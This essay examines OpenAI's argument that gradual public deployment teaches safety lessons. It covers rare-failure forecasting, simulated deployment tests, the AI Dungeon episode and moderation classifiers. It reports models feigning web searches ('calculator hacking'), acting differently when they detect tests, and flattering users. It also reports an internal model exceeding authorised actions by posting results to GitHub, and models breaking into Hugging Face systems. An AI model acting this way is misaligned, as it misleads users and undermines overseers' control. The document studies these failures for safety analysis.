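# OpenAI's 2022–2023 statements that real-world use teaches safety lessons

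## What OpenAI said in March 2022 and April 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing AI models in steps and widening access as it learns from each step. Deployment means making a model available for real use by the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. One of several reasons OpenAI has given for working this way is that real use teaches a developer things about the safety of its models that research alone does not. OpenAI made that claim in two posts on its website, in March 2022 and April 2023, and has since repeated it to the US Senate and a federal agency.

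### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The claim grew out of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI created in 2020. Such a model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and can write, summarise or answer questions. OpenAI had eventually published the weights of its predecessor, GPT-2, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. For GPT-3, it instead opened an API in June 2020, which let outside developers send requests to a model that stayed on the company's own computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: selling access would help pay for its research, smaller businesses could use models too large for them to run, and the company could respond to misuse more easily because it could change who had access. It also admitted that it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology, so it began with a private beta, a trial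 for approved customers only.

Two ideas in the later posts, that foresight is limited and that keeping control is valuable, were already reasons for building an API in June 2020. OpenAI could therefore hardly have learned them from running the API, the experience the posts draw on.

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the default on its API. It was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT, a related conversational model, followed in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. The March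 2022 post therefore draws on less than two years of use, mostly by developers and researchers. By the time of the April 2023 post, OpenAI had also seen four months of mass consumer use of ChatGPT.

### The 2022 post

Eight people signed OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022): Miles Brundage, Katie Mayer, Tyna Eloundou, Sandhini Agarwal, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Jan Leike and Pamela Mishkin. Agarwal, Leike and Mishkin had also worked on InstructGPT. The group opened by writing that deployment had taught OpenAI "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about misuse and safety. A few lines later they went further, citing insights "we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment".

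They drew three headline lessons:

- Misuse of the API often took other forms than the ones OpenAI had feared most. The company had prepared above all for political influence operations and met, among other things, spam for dubious medical products.
- Existing tests of language models often missed the risks that OpenAI saw in practice, so it was building its own tests and classifiers.
- Basic safety research turned out to be good business. Developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, although OpenAI had built it to make progress on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

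The last of these is an odd fit for the headline claim because it is a lesson about customers. Their preference is evidence that a piece of research sold well, but not that selling it improved the research.

The post also describes how OpenAI releases its models. Before release, staff analyse the risks using safety evaluations and red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses. They start with a small user base, as they did with GPT-3 and InstructGPT. They pilot new kinds of use with a few customers, review what developers propose to build, and cap how much each developer can request. Afterwards they hold retrospective reviews of safety incidents and major deployments. OpenAI aims to learn as much as possible at small scale and apply the lessons before launching at a larger one. It dropped the waiting list for its API only after it was more confident that it could detect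 and respond to misuse.

Brundage and his co-authors acknowledged that OpenAI had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. They also said OpenAI had been slow to act on some misuse where it had no clear policy, and that its internal attempts to measure the models' social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

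Two footnotes narrow the claim further. In footnote A, the authors say their lessons apply most to other developers who deploy through an API, though they expected some to carry over to companies that build their own applications or release models openly. In footnote B, they say they are not suggesting that everyone should adopt OpenAI's approach or that it suits every possible AI system, and that some models will benefit more than others from study before deployment. In the main text, they say they believed their approach had reduced harms "compared to a more hands-off approach". They did not compare it with longer private testing, which is the comparison a sceptic of early release would want.

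### The 2023 post and its moment

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* on 5 April 2023 with no named authors. It includes a few short paragraphs on learning from real-world use, and also covers children, privacy and factual accuracy. OpenAI wrote that it works hard to prevent foreseeable risks, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It said that no amount of research and testing would let it predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, so learning from real use was "a critical component" of making systems safer over time. Offering its best models through its own services and an API, it said, let it monitor for misuse, act on it, and build defences against what people actually did rather than what they might do in theory.

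That passage covers what people do with a model but omits faults in the model's own behaviour, which can hurt a user who meant no harm. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), included such faults when he wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company could not anticipate every "beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure of the technology".

The post came out during a difficult fortnight for OpenAI. On 29 March, Jeremy Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) reported on the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted powerful systems built only once developers were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. On 30 March the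 Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limit on ChatGPT's processing of personal data. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), it had opened an urgent investigation after wide media coverage of ChatGPT and a breach involving users' personal data and chat queries. OpenAI published the post just hours after President Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023).

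OpenAI mentioned none of this in the post, but it was probably replying, since it devoted sections to privacy and to children and pointed out twice that it had held GPT-4 back for more than six months. However, the argument from real-world use does not answer the open letter. The signatories wanted a stop to the training of new systems, while OpenAI was defending the release of finished ones. A laboratory could keep learning from how people used GPT-4 without training a successor.

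The Italian case bore more directly on the argument because Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) required, among other things, a proper legal basis for training algorithms on users' data. Such training is one of the main ways a company improves a product through its use. The authority accepted OpenAI's changes on 28 April, as DataGuidance (2023) reported, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

### The reasoning as an argument

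OpenAI wrote neither post as a formal argument. Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot identify some misuse and some failures before release.
2. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can see misuse and stop it.
3. What the developer sees improves its models and safeguards.
4. The failures that occur along the way are visible, and mild enough to learn from.

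Therefore gradual release is a needed part of making AI safer.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to OpenAI's own words. So is premise 3 for policies and defences against misuse, but OpenAI does not explicitly state it for RLHF in either post. The 2022 post does not mention RLHF by name, and the 2023 post mentions it once, in a list of things OpenAI does *before* releasing a system. In the 2023 post, OpenAI also says, under privacy, that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it and, under accuracy, that answers users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more factual.

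On its GPT-4 product page, OpenAI reported using more human feedback, including feedback from ChatGPT users, to improve the model's behaviour. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that lessons from deploying GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, had informed the new model's safety measures, including the gains from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These statements suggest that OpenAI believed deployment had improved its training on human feedback, but this is an inference from remarks on separate pages.

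Neither post states premise 4, which the conclusion needs. Nobody can learn from a failure that goes unnoticed, and if a failure is bad enough, the lesson comes too late. Starting small helps with harms that grow with the number of users, such as spam, but it helps much less with a harm that one customer could do. Near the end of the 2022 post, Brundage and his co-authors came close to raising the problem of unnoticed failures when they asked what kinds of safety incidents OpenAI might still be failing to detect.

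The conclusion also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that deployment is indispensable, because developers can't learn some of what they need to know in any other way. The weak reading is that deployment helps developers learn more, or learn it sooner. "Couldn't have gained" makes the strong claim, and "a critical component" suggests it too. "Far more than" fits either reading, and footnote B fits the weak one best. A single useful lesson from real use is enough to support the weak reading. The strong reading requires evidence that no feasible pre-deployment evaluation (any test made before a model goes into real use) would have caught a particular misuse. The fact that a misuse surprised OpenAI doesn't show this, because its tests may have been poor. Even the strong reading doesn't justify wide release, because a pilot with a handful of customers is already deployment.

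Both readings are separate from the claim that society needs time to adapt. In the 2023 post that claim has its own paragraph, and Altman listed it among the "other advantages" of iterative deployment. Society could need time to adapt even if developers learned nothing from release, and developers could learn a lot from private trials that gave the public no time to adapt. OpenAI has not always kept these claims separate. In a comment to a US agency on models with published weights, OpenAI (2024) described iterative deployment as putting AI into people's hands and helping society adjust, then supported this by quoting its 2023 passage about the limits of what can be learned in a lab.

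### The 2025 restatement and Brundage's objection

OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, this time giving something like a reason for premise 4. It had once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, as arriving in a sudden jump. In that case, it wrote, all a developer can do is practise for the moment by treating current systems with more caution than they seem to need. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Presumably failures would also grow gradually. OpenAI cautioned that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and said it might one day restrict a model to trusted users or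 constrained environments.

Critics questioned the assumption that each release would be a small step. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's would be like that. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supported iterative deployment for now but expected abrupt changes at which existing precautions would stop working. He thought the practice was good only if a developer also used it to find out when to stop.

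Brundage, the first-listed author of the 2022 post, had headed policy research at OpenAI but had left by the time of the new statement. Nolan reported that he praised most of it but objected to its account of GPT-2, which OpenAI now cited as an example of its earlier caution, based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the 2019 release, replied that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that nobody had based this on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried more that the passage made concerns look alarmist and set a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

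The documents of 2019 mostly support his account of the history. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 in February, with only a small version released. An update in May, with Brundage as first-listed author, added a medium version and defined "staged release" as a way to give people time to assess the models and to evaluate the effects of each stage. In August, OpenAI released a larger version and warned that malicious use, or a finding by its research partners, could still change its plans for the full model. It published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI still described the history this way in 2024.

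The 2025 version does have some basis, though. In 2019 OpenAI presented the exercise partly as practice, a test case for developers of more powerful future models. But developers can rehearse for stronger models without expecting a sudden jump in capability. The description "100% consistent" also leaves out a difference that matters for premise 2. OpenAI released the weights at each stage of GPT-2, so it could withhold the next size but could not monitor or recall the ones already released.

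The dispute over the burden of proof is harder to settle from documents. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later worried about the opposite error, using imagined future risks to justify present policy, in a reflection quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The four premises don't resolve his disagreement with Brundage, because they give a reason to learn from use without establishing how much evidence of safety a developer should have before release. The wording of the 2025 passage suggests that OpenAI was leaning toward Clark's concern. In the copy that thezvi quoted, the company described its earlier caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, though the word is "outsized" in the version now online.

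## Whether misuse and failures can be foreseen before release

When a developer calls a problem "unforeseen", it may mean that nobody thought of it, that nobody knew how common it would be, or that nobody tested for it. Real use is a good way to discover problems nobody imagined, and often the only direct way to measure how common a problem is. A problem that people imagined but never tested for is mainly a reason to improve the tests.

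### What OpenAI feared and what it found

In its 2022 post, OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, some in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to see so often. It did not distinguish new kinds of misuse from familiar kinds that were more common than expected. It had built its rules and detection systems mainly around misleading political content and, for Codex, malware, but it also found medical spam and users role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI said only that these had not featured "as prominently as influence operations" in its first risk assessments, which suggests that it had ranked them low but perhaps had not missed them altogether.

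OpenAI had identified spam as a threat but misjudged its likelihood. Its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, appeared in May 2020, a month before the API opened. The paper's examples of possible misuse are misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexting, which means inventing a story to trick someone into giving something away. Dubious medicines are among the things spammers are best known for selling. The paper also recommends the standard security procedure of identifying threats, estimating how likely each one is, and combining likelihood with impact.

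Racist role-play is a better candidate for a misuse nobody foresaw, since the paper's list does not include it. But *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) describes tests that researchers at CTEC, a centre that studies extremism, had run by September 2020 on material ranging from white supremacy to the QAnon conspiracy theory. People therefore knew that GPT-3 might write racist text. CTEC was worried about propaganda and recruitment, though, while OpenAI met users acting out fantasies. That purpose may have been a surprise, even though AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, was among the API's early customers. OpenAI then offered GPT-3 only through its private beta, so CTEC must have had access from OpenAI. A few outside researchers could therefore explore the risk of racist text without a wide release.

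It is hard to say how far the misuse OpenAI found differed from the misuse it feared. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and said only that it was looking for ways to share such statistics. It could also count only the cases it detected, which probably understate political manipulation, because a competent influence operation tries to pass for ordinary writing and is harder to recognise than spam for pills.

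A footnote about the length of GPT-3's answers offers stronger evidence for learning from use. People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand, so OpenAI capped how much text the model could produce at once. It then piloted long-form writing with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory because it depended on what real customers chose to do, but a small pilot was enough. OpenAI also concluded that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger, though the pilot alone could not show this.

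Many of OpenAI's complaints about existing tests concern things nobody had tested for. Some academic tests measured only bias about gender and occupations, others grouped everything under "toxicity", and some used multiple-choice questions to judge models that people use for writing. Careful researchers could have spotted these faults without data from customers. Two other complaints do depend on real use. The test prompts were written in a different style from real ones, and the tests missed kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found accompanied misuse.

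### Rare failures and the size of a test

Neither post makes the statistical case for OpenAI's claim, though it may be the strongest one. Suppose a model fails badly once in every ten million messages. If testers send it a million messages drawn from the same mix as real use, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%.

Suppose a model fails on average once in every 10 million messages, and testers send it one million before release. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to send about 30 million messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Over a billion messages after release, the expected number of failures is 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

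This calculation somewhat understates what laboratories can find, because good testers do not pick messages at random. A red team searches for failures and may find one that millions of ordinary messages would miss, although it will not learn how often that failure happens in practice. The calculation is also a problem for OpenAI's own method of learning at small scale before launching at a larger one, because a pilot of a million messages has the same 10% chance of revealing the problem as a laboratory test of that size. Random sampling mostly finds very rare failures after wide release, when they reach real people.

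### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures before they happened. Most of the team worked at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who had signed OpenAI's 2022 post.

They start from the fact that a model that refuses a dangerous request once may still answer it if someone asks many times. The chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour is its "elicitation probability". If testers ask each question once and get only refusals, all the questions look equally safe. If they measure the elicitation probabilities instead, some questions turn out to be much closer to succeeding than others, and the highest values hold information about what a larger batch would contain. The team converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and uses the ten highest scores to fit a straight line:

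log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are the line's fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger n gives an estimate of how dangerous the worst query in a larger deployment will be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line.

Much of the testing concerned requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts and models they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence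 or keyword, which takes little computation but only approximates the probability that a model gives an attacker useful help.

The forecasts covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from a million messages to a billion is the same increase, but the team did not try the method at that size because checking the answer would have cost too much. The method estimates how common a known problem will be, so somebody must first decide which behaviour to look for.

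Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries resemble real ones, and did not study what happens when they differ. They suggested that developers build their tests from past usage or small beta trials, and acknowledged that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new purposes for it.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes large-scale tests built from past usage. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. Automated graders count known kinds of bad behaviour in these answers, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with its forecasts.

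*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The paper also compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

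The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, to stop itself adjusting them to fit the results. It submitted them before release, then improved the simulation and revised them after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. On the main registered comparison, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

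Simulation can also find problems that nobody has listed in advance. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release, although they ran it only afterwards. They treated the result as limited evidence that the audit works, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their later forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers against an actual 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and fewer to changes in what users asked. Engineers may be able to reduce the differences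 between environments.

Models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that neither the 2022 nor the 2023 post mentions. Replaying real conversations also helps with this. When the team had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

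Deployment Simulation considerably weakens the claim that a laboratory cannot learn before release how people will use a model and how it will respond. OpenAI can now estimate many of a new model's failure rates, and might discover a new kind of failure, before customers use it. But the conversations it replays come from customers of earlier models. Outsiders also need a record of past conversations. When the team used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. OpenAI had no comparable record when it opened the API in 2020, so its claim was stronger then than it is now.

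The method is also better suited to finding faults in a model than to finding deliberate misuse. It simulates a single answer, so it does not show what a determined person tries after a refusal, and old conversations cannot contain uses that people would attempt only with a more capable model. According to OpenAI, the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the failure in the worked example is 50 times rarer than that.

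Researchers are still working on how to estimate the probability of very rare failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages, using moderately bad answers to find worse ones. They then multiply the probabilities of the stages. For example, three stages that each keep one case in ten give a probability of one in a thousand. They could estimate the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. However, they generated their prompts artificially and warned that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often such behavior occurs in deployment. To estimate that, a developer still needs to know what real users ask.

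### When failures are hidden or come too late

Better forecasts help only with failures that somebody would recognise, and premise 4 of OpenAI's argument assumes that failures will be visible and mild. The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged that kind of assumption in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth reasoned that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it does not work.

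Trial and error can fail when ability jumps suddenly, because the first system then has to be right, or when a model behaves well in order to deceive people. Most of Wentworth's essay covers more ordinary failures. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may stop reporting errors while the program keeps failing silently. A person who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator may never think to ask whether it could also make a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to show. A test would have needed to run for decades on a huge scale, and in effect the public took part in one.

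The petrol example counts against OpenAI's argument, since mass use revealed the problem only after it had caused harm. It doesn't support longer private testing either, because a laboratory would also have missed the harm. Wentworth argues that people need to understand a system well enough to know what to look for. He was also arguing about where the danger would lie if trial and error failed, not about how likely it is to fail.

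In October 2025, a researcher whose proposal Wentworth had criticised replied with *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. The proposal was to train an AI to be "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The researcher agreed that improving such a system step by step up to superhuman ability would be reckless, and put the chance of success at roughly 11%, but denied that anyone could know it would fail. Careful observers might notice a model becoming more capable and stop. Imperfect tests also provide evidence, just as a teacher who sees a student solve many different algebra problems has reason to think the student understands algebra. On this view, mild failures in weaker systems can teach people something about stronger ones.

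Wentworth answered in the comments that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related. Training a model to look corrigible rewards the appearance of corrigibility, whatever produces it. He accepted that some fields make progress through market feedback, provided that enough customers can recognise the problems. This condition seems the right test for what deployment can teach. Customers and staff can recognise spam or a model's false claim to have searched the web. They are much less likely to object to a fault that pleases them, such as the flattery that caused trouble for ChatGPT in 2025, or to notice one that a model conceals.

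### Learning from a model used only inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned from fairly mild failures. That year, it gave some staff access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone.

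To test the changes, staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment, and in part it is. The company had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. Arguably it had tested for the wrong thing, but it learned what to test for by watching the model work. However, only its own staff were using the model, in a limited and monitored way, so the episode gives no reason to think that public release was necessary. One of the two main examples came from an internal evaluation. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the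 model also published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This did little harm because the method only made training a small language model faster, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back a dangerous secret.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests before any release, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). eWeek reported that by August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

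On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, stating that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such training run continues. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, adds that someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time.

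These rules do not require OpenAI to predict every failure. Isolating a model and monitoring it closely can limit harm from a failure that nobody foresaw, if the isolation holds and the monitoring detects the failure. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the case hard to complete. In 2023 it had said that it needed to learn from real use because its ability to foresee problems was limited. By September 2026 it was asking for evidence of safety before a model had finished training.

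## What serving a model through an API lets its developer see

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers receives every request and sends back every answer, so it can monitor how the model is used, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 after publishing the weights. By 2022, in addition to reviewing customers' plans and limiting their requests, OpenAI had built classifiers to find text that broke its rules. It could also suspend an account or change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI had introduced the rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, but they also turned out to help customers control their bills.

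In *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, Duan, Kara and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards by where they act. Developers build some into the model by filtering its training data or training it further to behave well. These remain in the model when the developer hands over the weights, although people who hold the weights may be able to train them away. Monitoring and access control are part of the service, so the developer gives them up when it hands over the weights.

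Hosting a model therefore lets its developer look at what people do with it, but the developer's staff still have to look, and to recognise a problem when they find one. The history of the game AI Dungeon shows that being able to look doesn't guarantee either.

### AI Dungeon

A player of AI Dungeon types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using OpenAI's earlier, openly published technology, and that it attracted 100,000 players that month. In the game's early months, players noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they posted about it online.

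Latitude added GPT-3 to its game in July 2020. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual encounters involving children. So OpenAI had been able to look at this traffic for about nine months, but either had not looked or lacked a tool that could detect the problem.

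When players first posted about these stories, the game ran on a model that OpenAI could not monitor, so OpenAI could not have seen them in its own traffic. But the posts were a public warning about a customer OpenAI was about to take on. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, had also acknowledged within days of the launch that players were sending him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. Anyone who had read the game's forums before July 2020 could have predicted trouble without seeing any API requests. Monitoring could confirm that the same thing was happening with GPT-3, and could have measured how often, though OpenAI gave no figure. The API also gave OpenAI leverage over Latitude, which had a new moderation system running within weeks of OpenAI telling it to act.

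Latitude, by contrast, says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and approached OpenAI. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time and later co-wrote the 2022 post, wrote in a New York Times essay (reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*) that he discovered "a crisis" that spring. All three accounts could be true if Latitude saw the published stories and OpenAI's system found the private ones. But if Latitude has the order right, OpenAI first heard of the problem from its customer.

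Not all of this was misuse. Adler recalled that users sometimes started the sexual stories and the AI sometimes did. Players found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to further train its version of the game's model. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also been exposed to unsafe data. Some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Flagging a story for its content does not establish whether the player or the model introduced that content, so a flag alone is not enough to decide between banning the player and improving the training data.

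Latitude's rushed filter flagged a lot of innocent text. Wired reported complaints from players who could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Many were angrier that Latitude's staff would read flagged stories, which players had regarded as private. Latitude says that OpenAI required this manual review, and that Latitude ended it in August 2021 because it agreed with players that the review invaded their privacy. Latitude later changed its main AI provider. By enforcing its rules, OpenAI may have protected its service but lost the ability to see much of what the game's players did afterwards.

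The only published measurement came from a player who found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories. He downloaded several hundred thousand stories written over four days in April 2021 and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. That figure covers all kinds of explicit content, most of which Latitude allowed.

OpenAI did learn something from the episode that would have been hard to learn from a test. After months of debate, it banned all erotic uses of its models. According to Adler, the company worried that users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and it had no tools to manage that attachment. Testers paid to spend an afternoon with a model would not have become so attached.

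### Training a detector on real traffic

The best quantitative evidence that hosting helps a developer recognise unwanted content comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI first released in August 2022. The paper describes how the company built its moderation classifier, a smaller model that scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three. Adler co-wrote it, as did Sandhini Agarwal and Tyna Eloundou, who had also signed the 2022 post.

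Their main difficulty was that unwanted text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so a person who labelled 10,000 prompts at random would find about four. They therefore used a loop:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic (the requests real users send and the model's answers), mask personal information, and score every text with the current classifier.
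2. Choose a small part of it for people to label. Some texts come at random, so that the data still resembles real use. Others have high scores and are probably unwanted, and others score near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Balance the selection so that it stays varied, and have people label it according to written definitions.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set and start again.

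To test the targeted selection, the team ran the procedure twice from the same 6,000 public examples, once with targeted and once with random selection. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples and the team picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the targeted samples were unwanted, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or roughly 37 and two examples per batch of 2,000. Both runs used production traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how much having that traffic helped.

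A second experiment bears more directly on OpenAI's claim. The team trained classifiers on about 90,000 public examples, then on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and then on all of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from production. It tested each classifier on production traffic and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more unwanted text but usually causes more false alarms, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that guesses scores about the same as the share of unwanted texts in the test set, which is close to zero for a rare category.

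| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Violence | .490 | .532 | .640 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .779 | .911 |

The classifier went from nearly useless to useful at detecting self-harm. Some of this gain might come simply from having more data, since the last step changed both the amount of training data and its source. The synthetic examples offer a rough check. They slightly outnumbered the production examples but raised the self-harm score by .023, compared with .535 for the production examples. However, they seem to have been aimed largely at a different fault, the classifier's tendency to label phrases like "black women" as hateful, so the comparison is weak for self-harm. A fairer one would have added 60,000 more public or synthetic examples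 chosen for the same categories and labelled with the same care.

The order is reversed for sexual content involving minors, the kind of material found in AI Dungeon. Synthetic examples added .187 and production examples added .132. OpenAI could have reached most of its final score in that category without any labelled customer data.

Markov and colleagues also trained the classifier on 100,000 unlabelled production samples, using a method that pushes it to represent public and production text in similar ways. When all the labelled data was public, this raised the self-harm score from .063 to .281. Production texts were usually much longer than public ones and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate, so a record of requests is valuable even before anyone labels it.

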